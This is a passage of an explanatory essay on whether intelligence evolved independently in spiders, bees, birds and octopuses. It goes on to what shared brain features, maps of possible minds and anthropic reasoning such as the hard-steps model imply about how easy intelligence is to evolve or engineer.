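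### Trading time for brain size

The spider still has to work out which path leads to the prey, and its eyes make this slow. *Portia*'s two main eyes see fine detail, but only over a few degrees at a time. If the sharp part of its view covered 3 degrees by 3 degrees, the spider would need 200 looks to cover a scene 60 degrees wide and 30 degrees high. At one look a second, that would take more than three minutes.

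One proposal is that this slow scanning also saves memory. An animal that took in the whole scene at once would have to represent both paths, with all their bends, and compare them. *Portia* might instead look at the prey and follow the path back from it, one piece at a time. It would need to track only the piece it was looking at and whether the path was still unbroken. If it came to a gap, it could start again elsewhere. Once it reached the beginning of an unbroken path, it would need to remember only where to start walking.

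The spiders' behaviour fits this account. They fix their main eyes on one object after another before they set off, and they pay close attention to the start of the path on the way down. But an animal with such narrow vision has to scan to see anything, so the scanning doesn't prove that the spider's memory is small or that scanning makes up for it. A stronger test would interrupt the scanning. If the spider works backwards piece by piece, interruptions should cause more errors on paths with many bends than on simple ones.

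Bees may use a similar shortcut. *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* (2020) describes a task that seemed to require an abstract idea of how objects were arranged, but bees could solve it by scanning the objects one by one and responding to simple visual differences.

An animal can make up for a small brain by taking more time, but only if the problem doesn't change while it works. *Portia* may have several minutes to look around while its prey sits in a web, but a bird chasing prey through branches has to judge the whole scene at once. A small brain may therefore fail at a problem it could solve with more time.

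### Are bigger brains better?

If insects and spiders can do so much, it isn't obvious why other animals need large brains. Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, attribute part of the difference to body size. Large animals need larger neurons for basic physical reasons and have bigger muscles to control, so some of their extra brain tissue has little to do with intelligence.

Chittka and Niven argue that much of the extra tissue in larger brains consists of repeated copies of similar circuits. Copies improve precision because random errors tend to cancel out. If one cell's measurement is typically wrong by 10%, and the errors are independent, the average of 100 cells will typically be wrong by only about 1%. More circuits also allow finer detail, more simultaneous processing and more storage. In Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter* (2009), Chittka compares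 large brains to bigger hard drives. On this view, extra size is unlikely to produce new kinds of ability, which may depend more on how the parts of a brain connect.

Models of small networks of neurons suggest that telling numbers apart, paying attention and sorting things into categories may require very few cells. Evidence from behaviour has since grown. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* (2025) collects evidence that bees and ants can suppress a response, switch between rules and update what they have learned. *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees* (2025) found that wild bumblebees used spatial relations between objects flexibly, which great apes had not done in earlier experiments. This is only weak evidence that bees are better at this than apes, because the researchers couldn't control what the wild bees had experienced before.

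The bees' failures may or may not be due to their small brains. Macaques and wolves can solve the coiled string and untrained bees can't, which might indicate a kind of understanding that a small brain lacks. But extra neurons don't automatically make these problems easy. The crows that needed to see food approaching have far more neurons than a bee. Bridges and colleagues mention a similar result from great tits, which combined two steps to open a puzzle box only after learning one of the steps beforehand.

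A more serious objection is that enough extra capacity can amount to a new ability. To learn the two-step box alone, a bee would have to connect pushing the blue tab with sugar that arrives only after another action. It might need only a longer memory for recent actions. In Chittka and Niven's terms, such a memory would only be "more storage", but it could let an animal solve problems it couldn't solve before. Planning with several tools, as some New Caledonian crows seem to do, may also depend on remembering enough possibilities at once to compare them.

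Among birds, species with more neurons in the pallium tend to be more innovative. This suggests that the number of neurons matters, although Loukola told Scientific American that it doesn't correlate with cognitive ability. Bees show that an animal can solve some new problems with a million neurons, but it might do more with another hundred million.

The bee experiments also tested each ability separately, usually with new bees that spent hours or days on a single problem. An individual crow or ape can learn many such tasks and keep them distinct in memory for years. If large brains mainly add storage, as Chittka and Niven propose, they should help most when one animal has to remember many solutions and choose between them, and none of these experiments required a bee to do that.

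## Which features recur and how independent the cases are

Güntürkün and his co-authors drew up their list of requirements for complex cognition from birds and mammals alone, and they end by asking whether it also holds outside the vertebrates. Biologists can start to check this with octopuses, bees and spiders. The table compares these animals with one another and with apes. The pressures it lists are hypotheses. Most of what biologists know about learning in a bee's brain comes from fruit flies.

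| | Main constraint | Proposed pressure | Where control sits | How learning works | Lifespan and social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | Energy cost of a large brain | Finding fruit, group life | Neocortex, especially the prefrontal cortex | Reward signals act on a layered cortex | Over 40 years, bonds with several others |
| Crows and parrots | Weight in flight | Scattered and hidden food, partners and rivals | Pallium, especially the NCL | Reward signals act on unlayered associative areas | Often over 15 years, lasting pairs |
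| Octopuses | Soft arms, slow nerve fibres | Predators, rich seafloor habitats | Central brain, with much of the detail left to the arms | Connections strengthen in the vertical lobe | Mostly under 2 years, mostly solitary |
| Bumblebees | About a million neurons | Getting nectar from many kinds of flower | Brain, including the mushroom bodies | Dopamine changes connections in the mushroom bodies | About 8 days of foraging, life in a colony |
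| *Portia* spiders | Tiny body, narrow field of sharp vision | Hunting other spiders | Brain | Little known | Hunts alone |

### Many neurons in associative regions

Birds provide the best evidence that these neurons matter, because researchers have counted them in many species and compared the counts with behaviour. Brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues report that a rook has three times as many neurons in the pallium as a marmoset, a small monkey whose brain weighs the same. They also cite studies in which larger-brained primates, whales and insects showed more cognitive skill than their smaller-brained relatives.

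The evidence from cephalopods is only anatomical. *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2023) compares the lobe's 25 million neurons with about 40 million in a human hippocampus. A fruit fly's mushroom body has roughly 10,000 times fewer neurons than the octopus lobe. Nobody has shown that cephalopods with more neurons in this lobe are better at solving problems. The experiments on *Portia*'s choice of route didn't involve counting neurons.

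Flexible behavior can't require a large fixed number of associative neurons, because a bumblebee has only about a million neurons in total. The share of neurons in associative regions isn't a safe measure either, because it depends on which neurons are counted. An octopus's vertical lobe has about half the neurons in its central brain but only 5% of those in its whole nervous system. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, among animals with the same basic kind of brain, species with more associative neurons tend to be more flexible.

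### Circuits that spread signals over many cells

The octopus vertical lobe, the insect mushroom body and the mammalian cerebellum all spread signals over many small cells and then gather them onto a few. Bidel and colleagues call this pattern fan-out followed by fan-in.

The circuits differ in where learning happens. In a fruit fly, learning changes the connections leaving the small cells, after the signals have spread. In an octopus, it strengthens the connections entering those cells, so spreading and learning seem to happen at the same junction.

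Researchers have recorded from many single neurons in the crow NCL, but they can't tell whether it spreads signals in this way because they don't know how those neurons connect to one another. Crows also have a cerebellum, but that can't explain why they are clever, because other vertebrates have one too. *Five Breakthroughs*, a review of brain evolution, traces the cerebellum back to the earliest vertebrates because it is found even in lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split from those of other vertebrates very early.

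Changes to the cerebellum might explain more. *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals* reports that the outer parts of the cerebellum expanded relative to the middle in several separate groups of mammals. One section may have grown in apes and seals, and another in toothed whales. Birds fit the pattern only partly. Crows and parrots don't have a larger cerebellum than other birds, but parrots have a greatly enlarged relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum, and great apes have a large relay of their own.

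The size of the mushroom body, a learning circuit found in insects and some crustaceans, is also a poor guide to intelligence. *Shore crabs reveal novel evolutionary attributes of the mushroom body* describes mushroom bodies in shore crabs that are larger and more elaborate than those of any other crustacean or insect. Unless shore crabs turn out to solve problems better than bees, a large mushroom body isn't enough to make an animal intelligent.

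Researchers can also find resemblances too easily. The shore crab study considers comparisons of the mushroom body with the cerebellum, because both have parallel fibres, and with the hippocampus, because of where it lies in the brain. J. Z. Young compared the octopus's vertical lobe with both the mushroom body and the hippocampus. With so many structures and so many ways to compare them, some will match by chance. A match would be more convincing if researchers had predicted which structures should be alike, and in what respect.

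### Chemical signals that mark reward

An animal that learns from the results of its actions needs a signal of success or failure to reach the neural connections that produced the action. In mammals, birds and fruit flies, dopamine carries much of this signal.

In octopuses, the evidence for such a signal is indirect. Bidel and colleagues inferred it from the anatomy of certain fibres, and nobody has recorded from them while an octopus receives food or a shock.

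Young and colleagues proposed that signals of reward and punishment reach the octopus's small learning cells from outside. *Cephalopod Brains* points out that a later model of learning in honeybees is surprisingly similar. This agreement is encouraging, but it can't replace measurements. *Cephalopod Behavior* describes possible octopus counterparts of the basal ganglia, a group of vertebrate structures that help select actions and form habits, but warns that such comparisons across distant lineages are uncertain.

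Some kind of reward signal is very likely necessary for trial-and-error learning, but it is a much weaker explanation of intelligence, because fruit flies also have one.

### Activity that holds information over a delay

Many animals need to hold information for a short time. *Portia* loses sight of its prey while approaching it, and a bumblebee can roll a ball towards a flower it can no longer see. But mammals and birds are the only animals in which researchers have recorded the neural activity that holds such information, chiefly in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and the NCL of birds.

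Octopuses may use a different mechanism. A group of neurons can keep a signal going by exciting one another in a loop, but such loops are rare in the part of the vertical lobe that Bidel and colleagues traced. An octopus might keep the information in another part of its brain, or in brief changes to its synapses. In their 2025 paper, Bidel and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the vertical lobe is crucial for learning but that long-term memories are stored outside it.

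Recordings from octopuses and bees during the delay in a memory task would therefore be more informative than another recording from a crow. Similar bursts of activity would make the case for a shared requirement much stronger, while a different pattern would show that working memory can work in more than one way.

### Resemblances that don't track intelligence

Some striking similarities between bird and mammal brains are poor evidence of what makes a species intelligent. A pigeon's forebrain consists of specialised groups of regions joined by a few highly connected hubs, much like a mammal's. Güntürkün and colleagues note that many species have this layout whether or not they do well on cognitive tests, probably because it moves information efficiently. They suggest comparing the wiring of cleverer and less clever species within the same class, such as crows and pigeons.

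Birds and mammals also make similar mistakes. Pigeons, like monkeys, find it harder to tell two quantities apart when the quantities are close. But any system that estimates quantities with some random error will confuse 8 with 9 more often than 2 with 9, so this similarity could result from noisy neurons. A harder similarity to dismiss is that young corvids learn to keep track of hidden objects in the same stages as children, and make the same errors along the way. This might mean that the skills build on each other in a fixed order, or only that the later tests are harder.

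### What can vary

An animal that lacks a feature proves that the feature isn't necessary, but only for the abilities that the animal has.

There is strong evidence that intelligence does not require cortical layers, because the crow's nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) has none. Central control varies less among these animals than the octopus's reputation for decentralized control suggests, because the octopus's brain still learns and selects actions. None of the animals in the table is a good example of intelligence without central control.

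Group living and long life are harder to judge. Cuttlefish can wait for better food and remember particular meals, although they live short lives and form no lasting bonds. But the best evidence of choosing a tool for a particular future problem comes from New Caledonian crows, which are mainly compared with apes. Crows and apes both live for many years and look after their young. No one has yet given cephalopods an equally demanding test, so the evidence from them can't rule out that some kinds of planning require a long life.

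### Old parts in separately evolved brains

All of these lineages use neurons and synapses, and many of the same genes help build their brains, so they are not fully independent cases.

Birds and mammals started with the most in common. According to *Five Breakthroughs*, brains before vertebrates probably had counterparts of only three parts of ours: the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. Early vertebrates added at least five more, including the pallium, basal ganglia and cerebellum, and crows and apes inherited them all. They also share their main types of inhibitory neuron and some of the DNA that controls gene activity. Excitatory wiring and the later growth in neuron numbers account for much of what evolved separately.

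A single cell can combine inherited and new features. Güntürkün and colleagues describe a study of excitatory neurons in two parts of the songbird DVR that control song. In the genes that regulate other genes and help give a cell its identity, these neurons resembled cells from the lower part of a mammal's pallium, not the neocortex. But they resembled neurons in the mammalian cortex in the genes that affect how a neuron functions. Whether the songbird and cortical neurons are "the same" therefore depends on which genes one compares.

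Octopuses and insects separated much earlier, but they may not be fully independent cases either. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports similar gene activity in octopus vertical lobe cells and fruit fly Kenyon cells. It also notes that marine worms related to molluscs have structures like mushroom bodies, and that some biologists have suggested a common origin for them all. If so, the ancestor of insects, worms and molluscs already had a small learning centre, which later grew larger independently in the lineages leading to bees and octopuses.

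The likeness between the cells isn't enough to show that they were inherited from a common ancestor. The genes active in the octopus cells were especially likely to be ones associated with learning and memory, so the cells may be alike only because they do a similar job. A better test would be to look for the same cells in snails, clams and *Nautilus*. If they appear throughout the molluscs, including species with much simpler brains, inheritance becomes more likely.

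Deep homology therefore limits how much repeated evolution can prove about what intelligence requires. Dopamine's role in learning, for example, might be widespread because nothing else works as well, or because an early ancestor happened to use it and its descendants had no reason to change. The second explanation is less likely for a feature when different lineages use different cells or chemicals to do the same job.

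### Why octopuses widen the range

Maria Tosches has said that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain, at least in vertebrates. One possible reason is inheritance. Vertebrate embryos form the same main brain regions from similar cells, so evolution could enlarge or rewire those regions but was unlikely to replace them. Another possible reason is that few designs work, whatever an animal inherits. Fernando García-Moreno gave Quanta Magazine the example of pyramids, which people in Egypt and South America built independently because a pyramid is a stable shape for a very tall pile of stone.

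Comparing birds with mammals can't show whether their common features come from facing the same problems or from shared ancestry, because both apply. Octopuses are more useful because they face the same problems but share much less ancestry with either group. If octopuses lack a feature that all clever vertebrates have, that feature probably reflects vertebrate history. Bradley Colquitt, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Quanta Magazine that octopuses might also reveal absolute constraints on the evolution of intelligence.

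Octopuses learn without a pallium, which widens the known range of brains that can support learning. But the wiring of the octopus vertical lobe has more in common with an insect mushroom body or a vertebrate cerebellum than one would expect if almost any arrangement worked equally well, so Tosches's description of the world beyond vertebrates as a "wild west" may go too far.

Biologists have also studied only a tiny range of clever brains. Cephalopods are a single lineage, so their shared features might be accidents of their history. A second mollusc lineage with complex behaviour would be very informative, but no one has found one.

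### Maps of possible minds

Evolved minds may be only a small part of what is possible. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers from different fields work together to describe the structure of the "space of possible minds". He expected the space to have many discontinuities, because designs can differ in many separate ways. He didn't expect a smooth scale from no mind to a human one, or a single line dividing things with minds from things without.

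The AI researcher Murray Shanahan took up the idea in 2016, writing about "conscious exotica", conscious beings extremely unlike any life on Earth. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) describes a space that includes animals, extraterrestrials and artificial minds, as well as forms of intelligence that could have evolved but never did. The last group is the most relevant here and the hardest to study.

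Researchers can choose a few features as axes, place known systems along them and see which regions are empty. Biologists call such a map a morphospace. In the 1960s the palaeontologist David Raup made one for coiled shells, using measurements such as how quickly the tube widens. Real shells filled only part of it.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) presents three maps of this kind. One covers living systems without brains, such as slime moulds, another covers pairs of humans and AI systems, and the third covers animals with nervous systems alongside machines. The third map has three axes: computational complexity, interaction between individuals, and agency. Animals are spread widely along the agency axis, while machines cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a large gap between the two groups.

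Agency here means, roughly, how much a system's own choices matter to its survival. Let *V* be how far the system is from dying or breaking down, and let its policy be the rule by which it chooses actions. Then, in words:

*J* = expected total of *V* over a period of time, given the policy

agency = how strongly *J* responds to a change in the policy

An octopus has high agency under this definition because it may soon die if it gets a little worse at hiding. A chess program can start to play badly and keep running for just as long, so its agency is close to zero. Much of the gap between animals and machines therefore follows from the definition, because engineers usually build machines whose existence doesn't depend on what they do.

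Solé and colleagues suggest that the empty regions may be accidents of evolutionary history, the result of physical limits, or designs that nobody has tried. They lean towards the last explanation when discussing systems without brains, but later describe the gaps in all three maps as reflecting "deep constraints and trade-offs".

When no known animal has a particular combination of traits, we can't tell why from the absence alone, because each possible explanation predicts it. For example, we know of no octopus-like animal that lives for 40 years in a stable group and plans as well as a crow. Predators may have kept cephalopods from evolving long lives, or slow nerve fibres may have made larger and more complex brains impractical. Such an animal may also be possible, but no lineage happened to evolve that way. It could even exist without anyone having tested it.

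The size of a gap on the maps by Solé and colleagues isn't informative either, because they place systems only relative to one another and the distances have no units. Raup could measure shells, but no one can measure how far a bee is from an octopus in computational complexity. Different axes might also remove a gap or create a new one.

*The Morphospace of Consciousness* (2017) illustrates the risk of generalising from known cases. It maps organisms and machines by three kinds of complexity, one of them social. The conscious animals score fairly high on all three, so the paper suggests that such scores may be necessary for consciousness. But octopuses are mostly solitary, so if they are conscious, as many researchers suspect, consciousness can't require much social complexity. The pattern could simply reflect which animals people most easily recognise as conscious.

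Some empty regions have since filled up. Crows and parrots combine ape-like problem solving with 10-gram brains. A map based only on mammals would have left that region empty, and the energy mammalian neurons use would have seemed to explain the gap. Solé and colleagues give a more recent example from their map of humans and machines. The region for complex machines that hold rich conversations with people was largely empty until large language models arrived, so it had been unexplored rather than physically impossible.

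To explain a gap in the map, researchers need evidence from outside it. They can calculate whether a design would break a known limit, such as how fast signals travel, or check whether several lineages evolved towards the gap and then stopped. They can also try to build something that would fill it. Solé and colleagues point to lumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, which usually stay disorganised in uniform surroundings but can develop cortex-like layers when fluid flows past them. Success proves that a form is possible, but failure proves much less because the conditions may have been wrong.

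## Whether repeated evolution shows that intelligence is easy to produce

If crows and octopuses evolved intelligence separately, intelligence may not be very hard to produce. Long before highly capable AI existed, some people used evolution to argue that it was coming. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared building intelligent machines to achieving flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible well before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued that evolution produced human intelligence without any miracles, and that if evolution can do that, engineers probably can too.

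The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that engineers might use evolution's example in two ways. Engineers might copy the process, letting simulated creatures vary and compete until some became intelligent. Or they might take evolution's success as a sign that the problem isn't extremely hard and look for their own solution.

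In 2012, simulating the evolution of intelligence on a computer looked infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons, and allowed 10²⁵ for all animals. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, within a single year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second, depending on how detailed each neuron is. (The figures they list give about 10³⁴ for the low end.) The most powerful supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and a century of progress at the usual rate wouldn't have closed the gap. Engineers could skip a lot of what evolution did, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would make the task 10⁵ or 10²⁵ times easier.

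The more general argument avoids these numbers but needs two assumptions. The first is that if evolution can solve a problem without great luck, engineers can solve it too. The evidence for that has to come from engineering. The second is that evolution didn't need great luck to produce intelligence, and crows and octopuses bear on this assumption.

### Why our own existence may prove little

In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were absurdly hard to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find it on Earth, so the sonar of bats and dolphins is good evidence that evolving it isn't that hard. The same reasoning fails for human intelligence. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produced a civilisation, its members would still find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. This is an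 observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers can exist only where intelligence has evolved.

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on which rule we use to reason about it. There are two leading rules:

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The reference class is the group you count yourself as belonging to, such as humans or all intelligent beings.
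- The self-indication assumption (SIA) tells you to treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers. Shulman and Bostrom combine it with the self-sampling assumption.

They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and later learn that your room number is 10 or lower.

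| | Before you know your room number | After you learn it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| SIA | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

Under SSA, waking up is no evidence about the coin, because somebody wakes up either way. The low room number is evidence for heads, because everyone gets one after heads but only 1% of people do after tails. Under SIA, waking up favours tails by 100 to 1, and the low room number cancels this out.

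SSA and SIA also lead to different conclusions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under SSA, with intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is no evidence either way, since all such beings find that they evolved. Under SIA, our existence overwhelmingly favours easy evolution, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not hard.

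The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which more observers see what we see. We live on a planet that took about 4.5 billion years to produce us, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably, fewer observers would be in that position. SIA therefore tends to favour intelligence being fairly easy to evolve, but not so easy that it appears early and everywhere.

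Many people distrust SIA because it gives such a confident answer with so little evidence. It also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few*, judges several arguments for SIA to be flawed or inconclusive. But SSA also has a weakness, because its answers depend on the choice of reference class. If you count only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, SSA no longer favours heads in the coin example. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes another rule, which uses everything you know and remember but not the fact that you are one particular observer.

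Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule for reasoning from the fact that we exist as observers. The animal evidence matters most to people who accept the self-sampling assumption (SSA), because the self-indication assumption (SIA), even without that evidence, nearly settles whether intelligence is easy to produce.

### What crows and octopuses add

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line of descent. We could have existed on a planet where every other animal was as simple as a jellyfish, so we can learn something from finding clever crows, elephants and octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these animals are evidence against the idea that getting from the first simple nervous systems to brains like a crow's took extraordinary luck, which is one way intelligence might have been hard to evolve.

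An example with made-up numbers shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that birds and cephalopods each had a 0.3 chance of reaching their present level if that level is easy to evolve, and a 0.001 chance if it is hard. If the two successes were independent:

chance of both if easy = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

chance of both if hard = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The evidence is 90,000 times as likely if intelligence is easy to produce as it is if intelligence is hard to produce. Someone who began by thinking "hard" was 1,000 times as likely as "easy" would end up thinking "easy" was 90 times as likely as "hard".

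Now suppose that the difficulty lay in a single step, such as the evolution of an unusually adaptable kind of neuron, and that this step happened in the last common ancestor of birds and cephalopods. After that, each lineage had a 0.3 chance of evolving intelligence, as in the easy case. That ancestor was also ours, because humans and birds are both vertebrates, so we wouldn't be here if the step hadn't happened, however unlikely it was. Given that we exist, the chance that both lineages evolved intelligence is therefore 0.09 whether intelligence is easy or hard to produce, and the ratio between the two cases is 1 instead of 90,000.

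Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, as with the deep homology of eyes, some obscure feature of the common ancestor might have been essential for octopus-level intelligence. They also describe nervous systems as having evolved only once. If so, nervous systems could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve.

We don't know whether there was a lucky shared step, but even a modest suspicion makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, if intelligence is hard, the difficulty lay in the shared ancestor, and a 90% chance that it lay in the separate lineages:

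chance of both if hard = 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.009

The ratio is now only 10 to 1. Discovering more clever descendants of that ancestor wouldn't raise it above 10 to 1, because a lucky ancestor would explain them too. It would help more to find out what the ancestor's nervous system was like, or to find intelligence in a lineage that split off before that ancestor lived.

Octopuses are more valuable evidence than crows for the same reason. If the lucky step was the early vertebrate brain, which we share with birds but not with octopuses, only the octopus's intelligence counts against the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to produce. In the example, the ratio would be 300 to 1.

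### The step that happened once

Crows and octopuses have neither human-like language nor cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on what earlier ones made. As far as we know, only the human lineage has developed both. Shulman's slides list three ways to interpret the animal evidence: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between crows and humans, or the common ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. The existence of clever animals is compatible with all three, so it can't show which is right.

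An animal's abilities may also come from a kind of brain that can't be extended into anything like a human one. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are no use for most other tasks. If an octopus's brain is limited in this way, its evolution doesn't show that human intelligence is easy to produce.

The fact that human intelligence evolved only once may not show that it is hard to evolve, because the first species to develop advanced technology may prevent others from doing so by taking over their habitats or driving them to extinction. Researchers still debate whether modern humans did this to the Neanderthals. If it usually happens, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even if the last step to such intelligence is easy. This would explain why no other species has developed advanced technology since humans did, but not why none did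 so earlier.

The timing of human intelligence provides a little more evidence. According to *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver 2007), dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years. Suppose the step to human-level intelligence has been possible for that long, and that Earth will remain habitable for another billion years. If the step is so hard that it usually never happens, then on the rare planets where it does, it is about equally likely to happen at any time in that period, so the chance of it happening in the first 20 million years is only about 2%. Counting from 100 million years ago instead raises the chance to about 9%. Our early arrival is therefore some evidence that the step isn't extremely hard, though the evidence is weaker if large animals are likely to die out long before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

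Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, argues that building a human-like brain isn't the main obstacle to human-like intelligence. The human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain, and tool use, teaching, complex social life and learned vocal communication all occur in other animals. Arold suggests that human-like intelligence is rare because it usually harms the animals that have it more than it helps them, partly through the emotional and social complexity it requires. If so, its rarity in nature is weak evidence of how hard it is to engineer, since an engineer doesn't need a design that leaves more offspring. Arold acknowledges that nobody can estimate how likely all the necessary traits are to come together in one species. This weakens the argument, because the combination could be very rare even if each trait is common.

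### Lineweaver's case against convergence

Lineweaver, an astrobiologist, argues that evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence. He defines this intelligence as the ability to build and operate radio telescopes, which is the kind astronomers can search for. He argues mainly against the astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan, who saw a trend towards greater intelligence in the fossil record.

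The trend comes from graphs in which relative brain size rises steadily over 200 million years along the line leading to humans. Lineweaver responds with a graph of relative nose length, which rises just as impressively along the line leading to elephants, though nobody thinks evolution favours long noses in general. If we pick a species because it has an extreme trait, its ancestors will nearly always show a trend towards that trait. In most of the groups on the brain graph, relative brain size stayed about the same after they split from our line.

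Birds, dolphins and some other mammals are exceptions, since their brains grew after the split. Lineweaver replies that these cases aren't really independent. Animals with separately evolved eyes shared about 3.5 billion years of ancestry before separating for roughly 500 million years, so they were independent for only about 12% of their history. They inherited the same genetic machinery, which could be modified in only a limited number of ways. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* similarly argues that the results of puzzle experiments with crows would apply to other planets only if those planets had crows.

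However, the 12% figure is a poor measure of independence. Most of the shared years came before there were any animals, and counting them doesn't show whether the difficult steps towards intelligence happened before or after the lineages split, which is what matters. Lineweaver's point also weakens predictions about aliens, who share none of our ancestry, more than predictions about what engineers can build, since engineers can make computers without first having to evolve cells.

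Lineweaver also notes that octopuses and dolphins haven't built radio telescopes despite their large brains. This is a fair objection to the idea that a species with a large brain is close to building a civilisation, but it doesn't conflict with the claim that crow-level intelligence, which is far less demanding, evolves fairly easily. Coombs and Trestman, for example, argue that vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders) independently evolved complex brains, helped by a small set of traits for guiding precise movements by sight.

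Sagan thought that there might be many routes to a species capable of building telescopes, each unlikely but together fairly probable. Lineweaver objects that Sagan defined the target so narrowly that only one species on Earth has reached it, then assumed that aliens would reach it too. In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* (2022), the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris holds that something like a human was bound to evolve, yet that we are alone in the galaxy. *SETI in vivo* (2017) describes the claim that human-like beings are nearly inevitable as an extreme view, and attributes a milder version to the biologists Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould. Gould's inclusion is surprising, because he famously stressed the role of chance in evolution.

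The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, whom Lineweaver quotes, emphasised how many lineages never became intelligent. Mayr counted at least 28 phyla, the main branches of the animal kingdom, and found high intelligence in only one, though he doubtfully added the cephalopods. The 90,000-to-1 example counted two successes but no failures. If each of 28 phyla had a 0.3 chance of producing high intelligence, about eight should have done so. Including the other 26 phyla as failures reduces the ratio from 90,000 to about 9.

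But this mostly shows that 0.3 was too high. Two successes in 28 phyla suggest a chance of about 0.07 for each phylum. If "easy" means that, the evidence still favours it over 0.001 by about 760 to 1. This ratio overstates the case for "easy" a little, because 0.07 is the value that fits best, and it again assumes that the successes were independent. The phyla also didn't all have the same chance, since sponges and tapeworms have little use for a large brain. Even so, the evidence fits the view that animals sometimes evolve crow-like or octopus-like intelligence much better than the view that they usually do.

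### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that beings like us are rare. Humans appeared about halfway through what Carter took to be the Earth's habitable lifetime. The time needed to evolve intelligence has no obvious connection to the lifetime of the Sun, so it would be a coincidence if the two were about equal. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, so it evolves on only a few planets, and tends to appear late on those. He attributed the delay to a few "hard steps", each unlikely to happen within a planet's lifetime.

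The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the idea with five locks that take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick. Many people try to open all five within an hour, and you hear only about those who succeed. In one successful attempt, the times were 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The last three times were about the same, even though those locks take an average of 1, 10 and 100 hours. We therefore can't infer from the timing of hard steps how hard each one was, but we can get some idea of how many there were.

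Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives a simple formula for this. If there are *n* hard steps and a planet is habitable for a time *T*, then on planets where all the steps happen:

average time of the last step = *T* × *n* / (*n* + 1)

Most recent estimates put the end of Earth's habitability roughly a billion years from now. Humans therefore appeared about 80% of the way through the habitable period, which fits four hard steps, because the last of four would on average occur 4/5 of the way through. This estimate of four is rough because it is based on one planet. Hanson calculated that with seven steps, about 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. By the same reasoning, only about 1% would with 20 steps. Shulman and Bostrom use this reasoning to argue that there can't have been hundreds of hard steps, and that there was probably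 at most one in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. One very hard step on the way to language and technology is still possible.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. Carter had written that if intelligence evolves quickly, it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues suggest that we had to wait for the environment to change. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59% of the present level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and that Earth's atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the planet's history. Open fires need about 88%. Lineweaver asked who had occupied the "intelligence niche" a billion years ago, if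 there is one. A lack of oxygen is a good explanation for why it would have been empty.

Researchers usually look for hard steps among events that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and of complex cells. Mills and colleagues point out that such an event may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out, so it can look unique without being improbable. Plants and algae, for instance, can photosynthesise because an ancestor took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing only 90 to 140 million years ago, though biologists had long thought it happened just once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out about them.

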